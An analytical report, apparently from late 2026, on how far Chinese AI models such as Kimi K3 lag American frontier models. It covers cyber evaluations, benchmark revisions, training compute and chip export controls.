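The other part was a simulated attack on a company network. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, released about a month before Kimi K3, had reached step 11, so Kimi K3 closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leaders. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

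One reason to doubt these results is that the samples are small, though this matters much less for ExploitBench than for the network attack. Kimi K3 reached the last stage on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If its true rate were 9%, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 40, so its true rate is very probably below 9%, against nearly 50% for the leaders. On the network attack, the gap was one success against six. Two equally good models would show a gap that wide by luck about 6% of the time, so the average number of steps is better evidence there than the number of complete attacks.

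The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, the separate systems that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers use the models with safeguards on and would probably see much lower scores. This is a serious objection to using the results to judge who can misuse which model, but a weak one to using them to judge which lab has the most capable model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks, so the test compared both sides at something like full ability.

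A better objection is that the test was narrow. The way Moonshot's Kimi K3 was available at the time limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. All 41 ExploitBench tasks involve the same piece of software, so a model that is unusually weak on that software would look worse at hacking than it is.

### Four months on short tasks, seven or more on long ones

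UK AISI had separately estimated the lag of open-weight models, before it could test Kimi K3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on two types of test:

- On 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.
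- On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking in the first place.

UK AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Neither model had matched the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so the narrower gap may not last.

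UK AISI treats the longer lag on the network attack as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. UK AISI did no special tuning to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks its tests slightly underestimate them. That could explain why the lag is longer on the network attack only if tuning helps more on long tasks, which is quite possible.

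The Chinese models were cheaper. One long attempt at the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Does the gap grow with length, novelty and secrecy?

These results suggest that Chinese models come closest on short, familiar tasks with public tests and fall further behind as tasks get longer or less familiar, or their tests less public. Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, similarly thinks Kimi K3's brittleness may come from "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for well-known benchmarks at the expense of other work. He also suggests that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones.

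The evidence is strongest for a difference by task length. Arena ranks the same models in several tables, which allows a comparison across kinds of work. In late November, Qwen4-Max ranked ninth in front-end programming but 18th on agent tasks, which usually take many more steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 17th and 24th, respectively. Tencent's Hy4 ranked higher on agent tasks (21st) than in front-end programming (26th), so the pattern does not hold for every lab.

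However, a gap in scores can widen on long tasks even if the follower has no particular weakness there. Researchers describe a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. scaling01 estimates that this horizon doubles about every four months in software engineering. If a follower were seven months behind, the leader's horizon would then be 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4 times as long as the follower's.

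Say the leader's horizon is 10 hours and the follower's is 3, and the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. (These numbers are invented.) The odds are then the horizon divided by the length of the task:

| Length of task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 92% | 6 points |
| 5 hours | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| 100 hours | 9% | 3% | 6 points |

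The follower is equally far behind in every row, but the gap in success rates is small when both models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and larger in between. Both models now nearly always succeed on many of the older public tests, while many of the newer, longer tests fall in between. This would produce much of the apparent pattern even if the models generalised equally well.

Lags measured in months mostly avoid this problem, but they still vary between tasks. UK AISI's figures range from four or five months on narrow tasks to about seven or more on the network. In July, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's overall lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A difference of two or three months is worth taking seriously, but it is much less dramatic than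 the gap between scores of 0 and 20 out of 41.

FrontierMath is also the better evidence on novelty, along with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points in CAISI's April test. The pattern is weakest for test secrecy, because Kimi K3 did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, while UK AISI found one of the shorter lags on narrow tasks it wrote itself.

Some evidence runs against the pattern. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched its four-month-old rivals at all four levels of difficulty, from technically trained beginner to expert. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's best model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks take many steps. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes more reliably than GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, every publicly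 tested model scored 0% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench benchmark. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too. Irregular concludes that the gap on some long hacking tasks may be shrinking.

A simpler explanation, that labs do well on whatever they train for, may fit the results better. At launch, Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 points out that 24 tested vision or agents and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents. They also included little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 later did badly in hacking and on FrontierMath, both of which Moonshot had left out. It did well in front-end programming, which sells subscriptions, and in kernel writing, which saves labs money on chips. The Decoder suggests that training on the outputs of stronger models could also leave skills uneven. If Moonshot's priorities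 are the main cause, the weakness in hacking could disappear within one or two releases, but poor generalisation would be harder to fix.

### One champion or many specialists

Gul imagines many Chinese companies rather than a single champion, each ahead of its American counterpart at something different. They compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign companies. An American equivalent would be Uber Eats, AT&T, Intel, Stanford and Mozilla all training their own models and regularly reaching the top of world rankings.

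The depth that Gul describes is real, and CAISI noticed it as early as November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. In mid-November 2026, JRJ's list of the top 30 entries in front-end programming included models from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi and Tencent. The leading developers of open models also change quickly. By Lambert and Brand's count, Meta's share of the use of leading open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, when DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2%.

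But a field can have many good companies and few leaders. Gul's main example of a Chinese speciality is ByteDance's lead in video, but Google had taken first place more than three weeks before the article came out on 28 November. Moonshot's lead in front-end programming lasted about two weeks. A lab that took first place twice a year for two weeks each time would lead for about 8% of the year. Gul's crowd could still lead at something on most days if it had enough members and enough fields to compete in, but the leads would be small, brief and hard to predict.

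scaling01 offers a more basic objection, which is that some abilities matter far more than others. If time horizons in software keep growing at the current rate for another two or three years, models will do work that takes people months or years. Whoever has such a model first will have an enormous advantage, because it can speed up nearly everything else, including research on the next model. A lead in video gives its owner customers and perhaps a lot of money, but does little to improve a lab's next general-purpose model. And a company with the best general model and plenty of chips can enter a speciality when it chooses, much as Google did in video.

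This seems right about what matters most, but specialities still matter. A film studio wants the best video model and doesn't need it to prove theorems in number theory. Hacking is also a speciality, and a model that excelled only at hacking could still do great damage.

The disagreement depends on whether a lab can specialise in AI research. If that research consists mostly of skills that a lab can train one at a time, as seems possible with kernel writing, a Chinese lab might lead at it without having the best general model. If it mostly takes long projects on unfamiliar problems, the results on agents, hacking and FrontierMath all point to an American advantage. There is still little evidence for the first possibility. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 wrote a compiler for GPU code that matched or beat the standard tools on the tests it supports, and designed a small chip in one 48-hour run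 without help. Clark calls this suggestive, but notes that Moonshot doesn't mention using any of this work to train Kimi K3.

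## Did Kimi K3 close the gap in July 2026, and what happened next?

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 is a natural test of the two claims about who sets the frontier. If a few Western labs set it, K3 should have stayed behind them and fallen further back as they released new models. If a wider group does, K3 or another Chinese model should have taken first place overall within a few releases, or at least stayed near the top.

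### The launch

K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it much larger than any earlier open-weight model. The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57 on the Intelligence Index, 13 points above Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. Only Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) scored higher. K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can run workflows across several business programs, and second on AA-Briefcase, the firm's private test of long office projects.

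Kimi K3 also had weaknesses. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes up an answer when it should decline to give one, was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6. It was slow too, averaging 56 minutes per office task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Moonshot's own tests gave similar results. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Arena's users ranked it first in front-end programming, where no Chinese model had led before.

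Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Gordon's (2026) *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. About a week before Kimi K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* contrasted that claim with Moonshot's staff of roughly 300.

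On launch day Google's shares fell 4.4%, SpaceX's 3.1% and Nvidia's more than 2%. DW called K3 the latest Chinese model to rock financial markets, though share prices move for many reasons. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called the result "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that he was also arguing for light regulation, and that fear of China helps that argument.

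K3 was one of four big launches in eight days. SpaceX, OpenAI and Meta had all released new models the week before. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six labs now had a model above 50 on the Index, up from two in early June, and four of the six were American. Chinese labs were therefore only part of the reason that more labs had top-scoring models that summer.

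### From "caught up" to eight months behind

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* made the boldest claim, that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Its main evidence was votes on Arena, where K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end programming and Claude Opus 4.8 on general requests. K3 also cost 40% less than Opus. The article added that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer models that could restore some of that lead. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that K3 had been out for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work.

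Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, agreed with the bold reading in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as writing that K3 had toppled the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. The article's headline puts the new gap at a couple of weeks. That figure is hard to reconcile even with the Intelligence Index, on which Fable 5 had passed K3's score on 9 June, more than five weeks before K3 came out.

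In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, estimated the gap at three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. He ranked Moonshot third in the world by its best model, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and noted that K3 came second on another broad ranking, the Vals AI index. He also argued that K3 and DeepSeek's R1 succeeded for different reasons. In his account, DeepSeek was unusually quick to copy one new idea, models that reason before answering, while Moonshot improved its data, algorithms and model design together, with at most a little help from distillation. If he is right, K3's gains were less likely to be a one-off.

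Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the gap was at least four months, with a median guess of six. He expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had run all its tests at maximum effort. K3 was clearly behind Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so the gap could hardly be less than three months. He thought Moonshot was further behind in pretraining, the first stage of training, than in post-training.

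The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked at pretraining separately. K3's total size is a poor guide to its quality because the model activates only 16 of its 896 "experts", or blocks of parameters, for each token. Greenblatt instead used the amount of computation K3 does per token, and placed its pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. After allowing for K3's other advantages, he estimated a lag of about eight months.

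A sceptical opinion article, summarised in OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, called K3 a good model but not a frontier one, and said it was probably not dangerous at hacking. A week after the launch, British and American government testers broadly confirmed that K3 was weak at hacking.

### One model, two lags

scaling01 shows how much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests, by applying the same rule to the same model on two indexes. The rule finds the American models that scored just below and just above K3, and counts the time since each came out.

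- On the Intelligence Index, K3's 57 falls between Claude Opus 4.8 (56), launched 49 days earlier, and Fable 5 (60), launched 37 days earlier. The lag is therefore 1.2 to 1.6 months.
- On a preliminary version of the ECI, K3's 155.5 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, both from early 2026. The lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months.

In July, agent tasks and coding, the areas where Moonshot had reported most of its results, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The preliminary ECI also used very hard mathematics, chess puzzles and short factual questions. K3 was much less impressive in the mathematics.

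The preliminary ECI estimate has held up well. Epoch AI's September data put K3 at 157.3, nearly two points higher but still between the same two American models. The best-supported estimate of K3's lag in general capability on launch day is four to five months.

| Reading | Gap in July 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | None | Arena votes |
| Fedasiuk | None | K3's performance against the usual six to eight months |
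| scaling01, Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | Tests weighted towards agents and coding |
| Lambert | 3–5 months | Several leaderboards and Moonshot's technical account |
| scaling01, ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | A wider mix of tests |
| Mowshowitz | 6 months (at least 4) | Tests, adjusted for expected performance in practice |
| Greenblatt | About 8 months | Pretraining only |

The bottom five rows conflict less than they seem to. Greenblatt was estimating only one stage of training, and good post-training can partly make up for weaker pretraining. Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how far to trust the benchmarks.

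### Why a follower looks closest on launch day

Timing explains part of the remaining spread. By Epoch AI's rule for comparing countries, the gap was about 4.4 months on the day K3 came out, and it then grew daily. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days later, on 23 October. If no other Chinese lab had passed K3 by then (none had by 1 September), the gap would have reached 7.6 months on the eve of that launch:

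- gap at launch: 4.4 months
- gap just before the next launch: 4.4 + 3.3 ≈ 7.6 months
- average over the cycle: about 6 months

Lambert's estimate of three to five months fits the first of these figures, Mowshowitz's six months fits the average, and the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek in April is near the top of the range. All three could therefore be roughly right about the same lag.

The gap in points also changes when American labs release models. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was leading the Index with 63 by 6 August, so K3 had been three points from first place for at most three weeks.

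The table shows the gap on the Intelligence Index from the day before K3's launch to December. Comparisons are safest between rows with the same version number, ignoring the decimal places that mark small fixes.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 4.1 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 51 (GLM-5.2) | 9 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
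| 6 August | 4.1.1 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | about 57 (Kimi K3) | about 6 |
| September | 4.3 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | about 44 (Kimi K3) | about 9 |
| 24 October | 4.3.2 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 12 |
| 8 December | 5.0.2 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 18 |

*Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports K3's later score of 44. The September change of tests lowered K3's score by about 13 points, slightly more than it lowered the scores of its American rivals GPT-5.6 Sol (12 points) and Fable 5 (10 points).

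The October launch repeated the July pattern. K3.1 Pro came fourth with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and was again three points behind the leader. It was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

### The October revision

The models did not change, so the score changes come from the revised tests alone. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 before and after the revision. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46. In four days, Moonshot's model went from 2 points ahead of OpenAI's to 11 behind, and its gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

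Artificial Analysis says it dropped three tests from the Index, covering office work (GDPval-AA), scientific programming and long documents, and halved the weight of a fourth. That freed 30% of the Index for two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. The firm also replaced three older tests with harder or cleaner versions. Huxiu calculates that tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60% of the total weight, and that four complex agent tests now make up 55%.

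The published results show where K3.1 Pro lost ground to Opus 5.5. Multiplying the difference on each test by the test's weight gives its contribution to the 12-point gap:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
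| FrontierCode 2.0 (real software projects) | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

The FrontierCode figure for K3.1 Pro is an upper limit. Artificial Analysis counts K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, and the best score of any open-weight model was 28%, by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

These four tests account for about 11 of the 12 points but only half of the Index's weight. On the other half as a whole, K3.1 Pro nearly matched the best model in the world.

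The new version's greater use of private questions therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, though it is usually said to have exposed Chinese models. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond produced more than half of the gap, and neither is part of the 60% of the new version that is private. In July, K3 had come second on AA-Briefcase, which is private. Private questions may still matter on FrontierCode, but they cannot be the main cause of the gap.

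A weakness in advanced science fits the gap better than the greater weight on long agent work, which also doesn't explain all of it. HLE-Diamond consists of single questions, and K3.1 Pro led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks take many steps. Three of the four tests in the table are mostly about research or expert knowledge, and they account for about 8.5 of the 12 points. K3 was already weak in hard mathematics in July.

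Artificial Analysis had begun the revision seven weeks before K3.1 Pro appeared. In early September it announced that a version 5 was coming and described the changes it made then as early parts of that version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It gave the same reasons for those changes as for the later ones: harder and more realistic tasks, and more private questions to prevent gaming. A sceptic could still point out that an American firm changed its tests four days after a Chinese model came close to the top, and dropped one (GDPval-AA) on which K3 had done well. But the new tests also left more room for a better model to score above the rest.

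Whether 3 points or 12 is the better measure of the gap depends on the question. A company that wants a model for office automation would learn more from the old mix. The new mix is better for judging which lab has the most capable model, because a lead is likely to matter most in research and top models were already scoring close to the maximum on several of the older tests.

### The American releases of November

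The rest of the change came from new models. Between 27 October and 8 December, the best American score rose from 58 to 65. The best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47, but that may not reflect a better model. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on its physics test in November, and K3.1 Pro's score rose from 46 in October to 47 by December. MiniMax's M4, launched on 3 December, also scored 47. The regrading may have raised some American scores too, so the true American gain could be slightly less than 7 points.

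The gap grew from 3 points on 24 October to 18 on 8 December. About 9 of the 15 added points came from the change of tests and 6 from what the labs released afterwards. Artificial Analysis reported the 12-point gap in its announcement of the revision. The 18-point gap comes from Huxiu's reading of the firm's table, and ifeng published the same top scores two days earlier, 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro.

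Poor timing for the Chinese labs does not explain the December result. M4 was five days old when Huxiu counted, while Fable 5.2 had been out for a month. If a follower looks closest to the leader on launch day, the timing should have been fairly good for them.

The five best Chinese models ranked 12th, 13th, 15th, 16th and 17th, and came from five different companies. But each of the three leading American companies had a model below its flagship that beat all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 55 and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 54.

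Chinese models' price advantage shrank as well. Axios had argued in July that K3 could upset the market without being the best model, because it was nearly as good as the leaders and cheaper. K3 then cost $0.94 per task on the Index, against $2.75 for Fable 5, although GPT-5.6 Sol cost only $1.04. By December, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Open weights remain a good reason to choose a Chinese model, but customers who only want a cheap, strong hosted model now have an American option.

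### Is the lag shrinking?

The fairest way to look for a trend is to compare the gap on launch days. The gap on the ECI fell to 5.7 months when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January, and to 4.4 months when it released K3 in July. That is some evidence of catching up, but two launches are very few, and the result depends on when American models came out. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro a month earlier, K3's gap would have been about 5.4 months, nearly the same as K2.5's. Mowshowitz also noted that K3's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The model still surprised people who had expected Chinese progress to slow down.

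The launch-day gap on the Intelligence Index was 3 points in both July and October, which suggests that Moonshot was keeping pace but not catching up. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which avoids the change of tests by putting models from different periods on one continuous scale. On that scale, K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A model can lag by about three months and still be 12 points behind if the leaders are improving fast enough.

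scaling01 predicted part of what came next. The July article argued that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, whose training had presumably finished. Both were out by early September, and K3 was then about 9 points behind, as far back as GLM-5.2 had been the day before K3's launch. Over the whole period from July to December, first place on the Index passed to a new American model at least four times, and never to a Chinese one.

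The first of the two claims therefore held up well. K3 took first place in one kind of work for about two weeks, which fits the weaker form of the rival claim, that Chinese labs will lead in particular areas. The stronger form, that first place overall will pass back and forth between countries, got no support. The larger group seen in July did not last either. Six labs were then within 9 points of the leader, but by December three companies held the whole top ten.

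Axios made one argument that later results did not refute: China had shown it could close a gap quickly, even if American labs pulled ahead again. K3.1 Pro closed the gap in October, at least on the tests then in use, but the American releases of November set a harder target. Chinese labs have usually needed six to seven months to pass an American record, so the lag will have grown unless one passes Fable 5.2 by about June 2027.

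## How far do computing power and money limit who can lead?

The companies that pulled ahead in November have far more computing power than any Chinese lab is known to have, and more money to buy it. But several rich labs with plenty of chips are also behind, so hardware alone can't explain the lead.

### Three uses for the same chips

A lab divides its chips between training, experiments and serving. Training here means the final run that produces a model. Before that run, researchers use smaller experiments to try a new design, scoring rule or mix of data, and keep whatever works. Serving, also called inference, means answering users' requests.

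More computing power lets a developer train a bigger model, use more text or extend post-training. It also lets researchers test more ideas, and the good ones carry over to every later model. These experiments become more valuable if AI agents take over part of the research. Computing power also lets the developer serve more customers, whose payments buy the next batch of chips.

The final training run takes a smaller share of a lab's compute than most people expect. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving models to users and everything else, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the compute it didn't use for serving went to experiments.

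Some rough arithmetic shows why. Analysts measure fleets of chips in H100s, after a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training typically gets perhaps 40% of that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations:

- 6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.65 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 1.65 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 ≈ 1.9 million chip-days

OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, equal to about 1.7 million H100s, could have done that in little more than a day.

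A shortage of chips often shows first in serving. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek began cutting off free users' long conversations, and that users noticed daily caps and a limit on the length of their requests. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that answering casual users' short questions in China takes only about 1,000 H100s, while serving businesses that build on Chinese models takes about 50,000, or 21% of all serving. At that share, serving the whole country would take about 240,000 H100s, less than a third of half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

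Open weights ease this limit because anyone with chips can serve a downloaded model. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A Chinese developer can reach foreign customers this way without owning the hardware, but it gains no extra chips for experiments, and the data centre's operator probably keeps much of the revenue.

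### How much does each lab have?

The table converts the best available estimates to H100s. The 2025 figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, with ranges it thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Lab | End of 2025 | 90% range | End of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | about 4.5 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | – |
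| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | about 4.5 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | – |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | – |
| ByteDance Seed | – | – | about 0.9 million |
| DeepSeek | – | – | under 0.13 million |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed how much power its chips can draw: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each parent company's hardware goes to its AI lab.

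These estimates cover the compute that labs use, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates from the compute they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, and that five American companies own over 70% of the total. DeepMind therefore uses perhaps a third of what Google has. Google could raise DeepMind's share faster than a rival could build a data centre, but it would have to take the chips from cloud customers or its other products.

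The much-repeated claim that the leading American labs have over 36 times DeepSeek's computing power is a projection for the end of 2026. Huxiu credits it to a report that the Center for Technology & Statecraft published in early December. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would each control the equivalent of about 1.8 million B300s, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. ByteDance's Seed team would have a fifth as much, or about 360,000, and DeepSeek would have fewer than 50,000. A B300 does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100.

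Huxiu gives no margin of error, but the American figure is believable. It implies that OpenAI's fleet grew about 2.6-fold in 2026. The fleet had quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute.

The 36-fold gap is a poor measure of the difference between the two countries, though, since it compares two of the world's richest labs with a small one. The United States as a whole has roughly seven times China's compute, according to the Hoover Institution's November essay *America and China*. Even this ratio leaves out a Chinese disadvantage, because the many competitors that Gul admires, a dozen or so developers, have to share too few chips.

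DeepSeek's case shows that chips and capability are only loosely connected. Its projected fleet at the end of 2026 is about the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI puts at 103,000 H100s, so DeepSeek is about three years behind in chips. But the full version of V4-Pro, released in August, scored about the same as an American model from the previous December, so DeepSeek was only about eight months behind in capability.

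### What did 16 times the compute buy in 2025?

Epoch AI's figures for 2025, now history, allow a closer look at single models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

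GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and scored about 5 points higher, a gap equal to some four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but their ratio would have to be off by a factor of more than seven for Grok 4 to have used less compute. Kimi K2 Thinking used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 19 points higher because of better methods, which spread among labs in the years between the two models.

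Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. If capability rises 14 ECI points a year, that rule predicts that GPT-5 should have been 17 to 33 points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. The actual gap was 5 points. Adjusting for Kimi's release three months later might raise it to 8 or 9, about half the low end of the prediction. The rule also predicts that a sevenfold national advantage in compute should produce a lag of 10 to 20 months, but most measurements fall between four and nine. The rule seems to give compute too much weight, at least for followers, who can learn from what the leaders have done.

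More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, and a large advantage in training compute has produced a lead of months rather than years. But comparing single training runs understates the value of compute. The cost of GPT-5's final run, for example, excludes the experiments OpenAI used to work out how to train it. A lab with more chips can test many more approaches before it commits to one, and it can start again if a run fails.

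Results from 2026 fit this view. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, the best American model was about 5 ECI points ahead. A year later the gap was up to 17 points. Other things also changed over that year, so this is only weak evidence that the larger fleets are helping.

### What can Chinese labs buy or rent?

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Exporters need a licence for any chip above set performance thresholds, so Nvidia made weaker chips for the Chinese market. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of these, the H800. Nvidia lost billions of dollars on a later one, the H20, when Washington began to require licences for that too.

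In December 2026, the H200 is the most powerful chip licensed for sale to China. It belongs to the generation before Blackwell and uses the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that it exceeds the export control thresholds almost tenfold. President Trump refused to let China have the B30A, a Blackwell chip. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that Beijing is trying to do without American chips to encourage its own industry, so Chinese labs may not get every H200 that Washington would allow.

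American companies are also short of chips. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, argued in May that every chip exported to China is one fewer for companies in the United States and allied democracies. If so, an export licence can narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers by reducing the American supply of chips as well as increasing the Chinese supply.

Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips to China's supply. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia, and an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. US officials also feared that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, and issued guidance to stop such purchases, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia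 Blackwells*.

But the largest gap in the controls was that, until November, Chinese companies could legally use chips they could not import by renting them in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a likely figure of about 670,000 H100s in May 2026, and cites another estimate of about 1 million. On the higher estimate, China had at most 1.25 million H100s of its own, so renting would have increased its supply by at least 80%, and rented chips could be more than 40% of everything its companies used. The article stresses that nobody really knows the number. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that the Commerce Department began mapping these rentals after the launch of Kimi K3.

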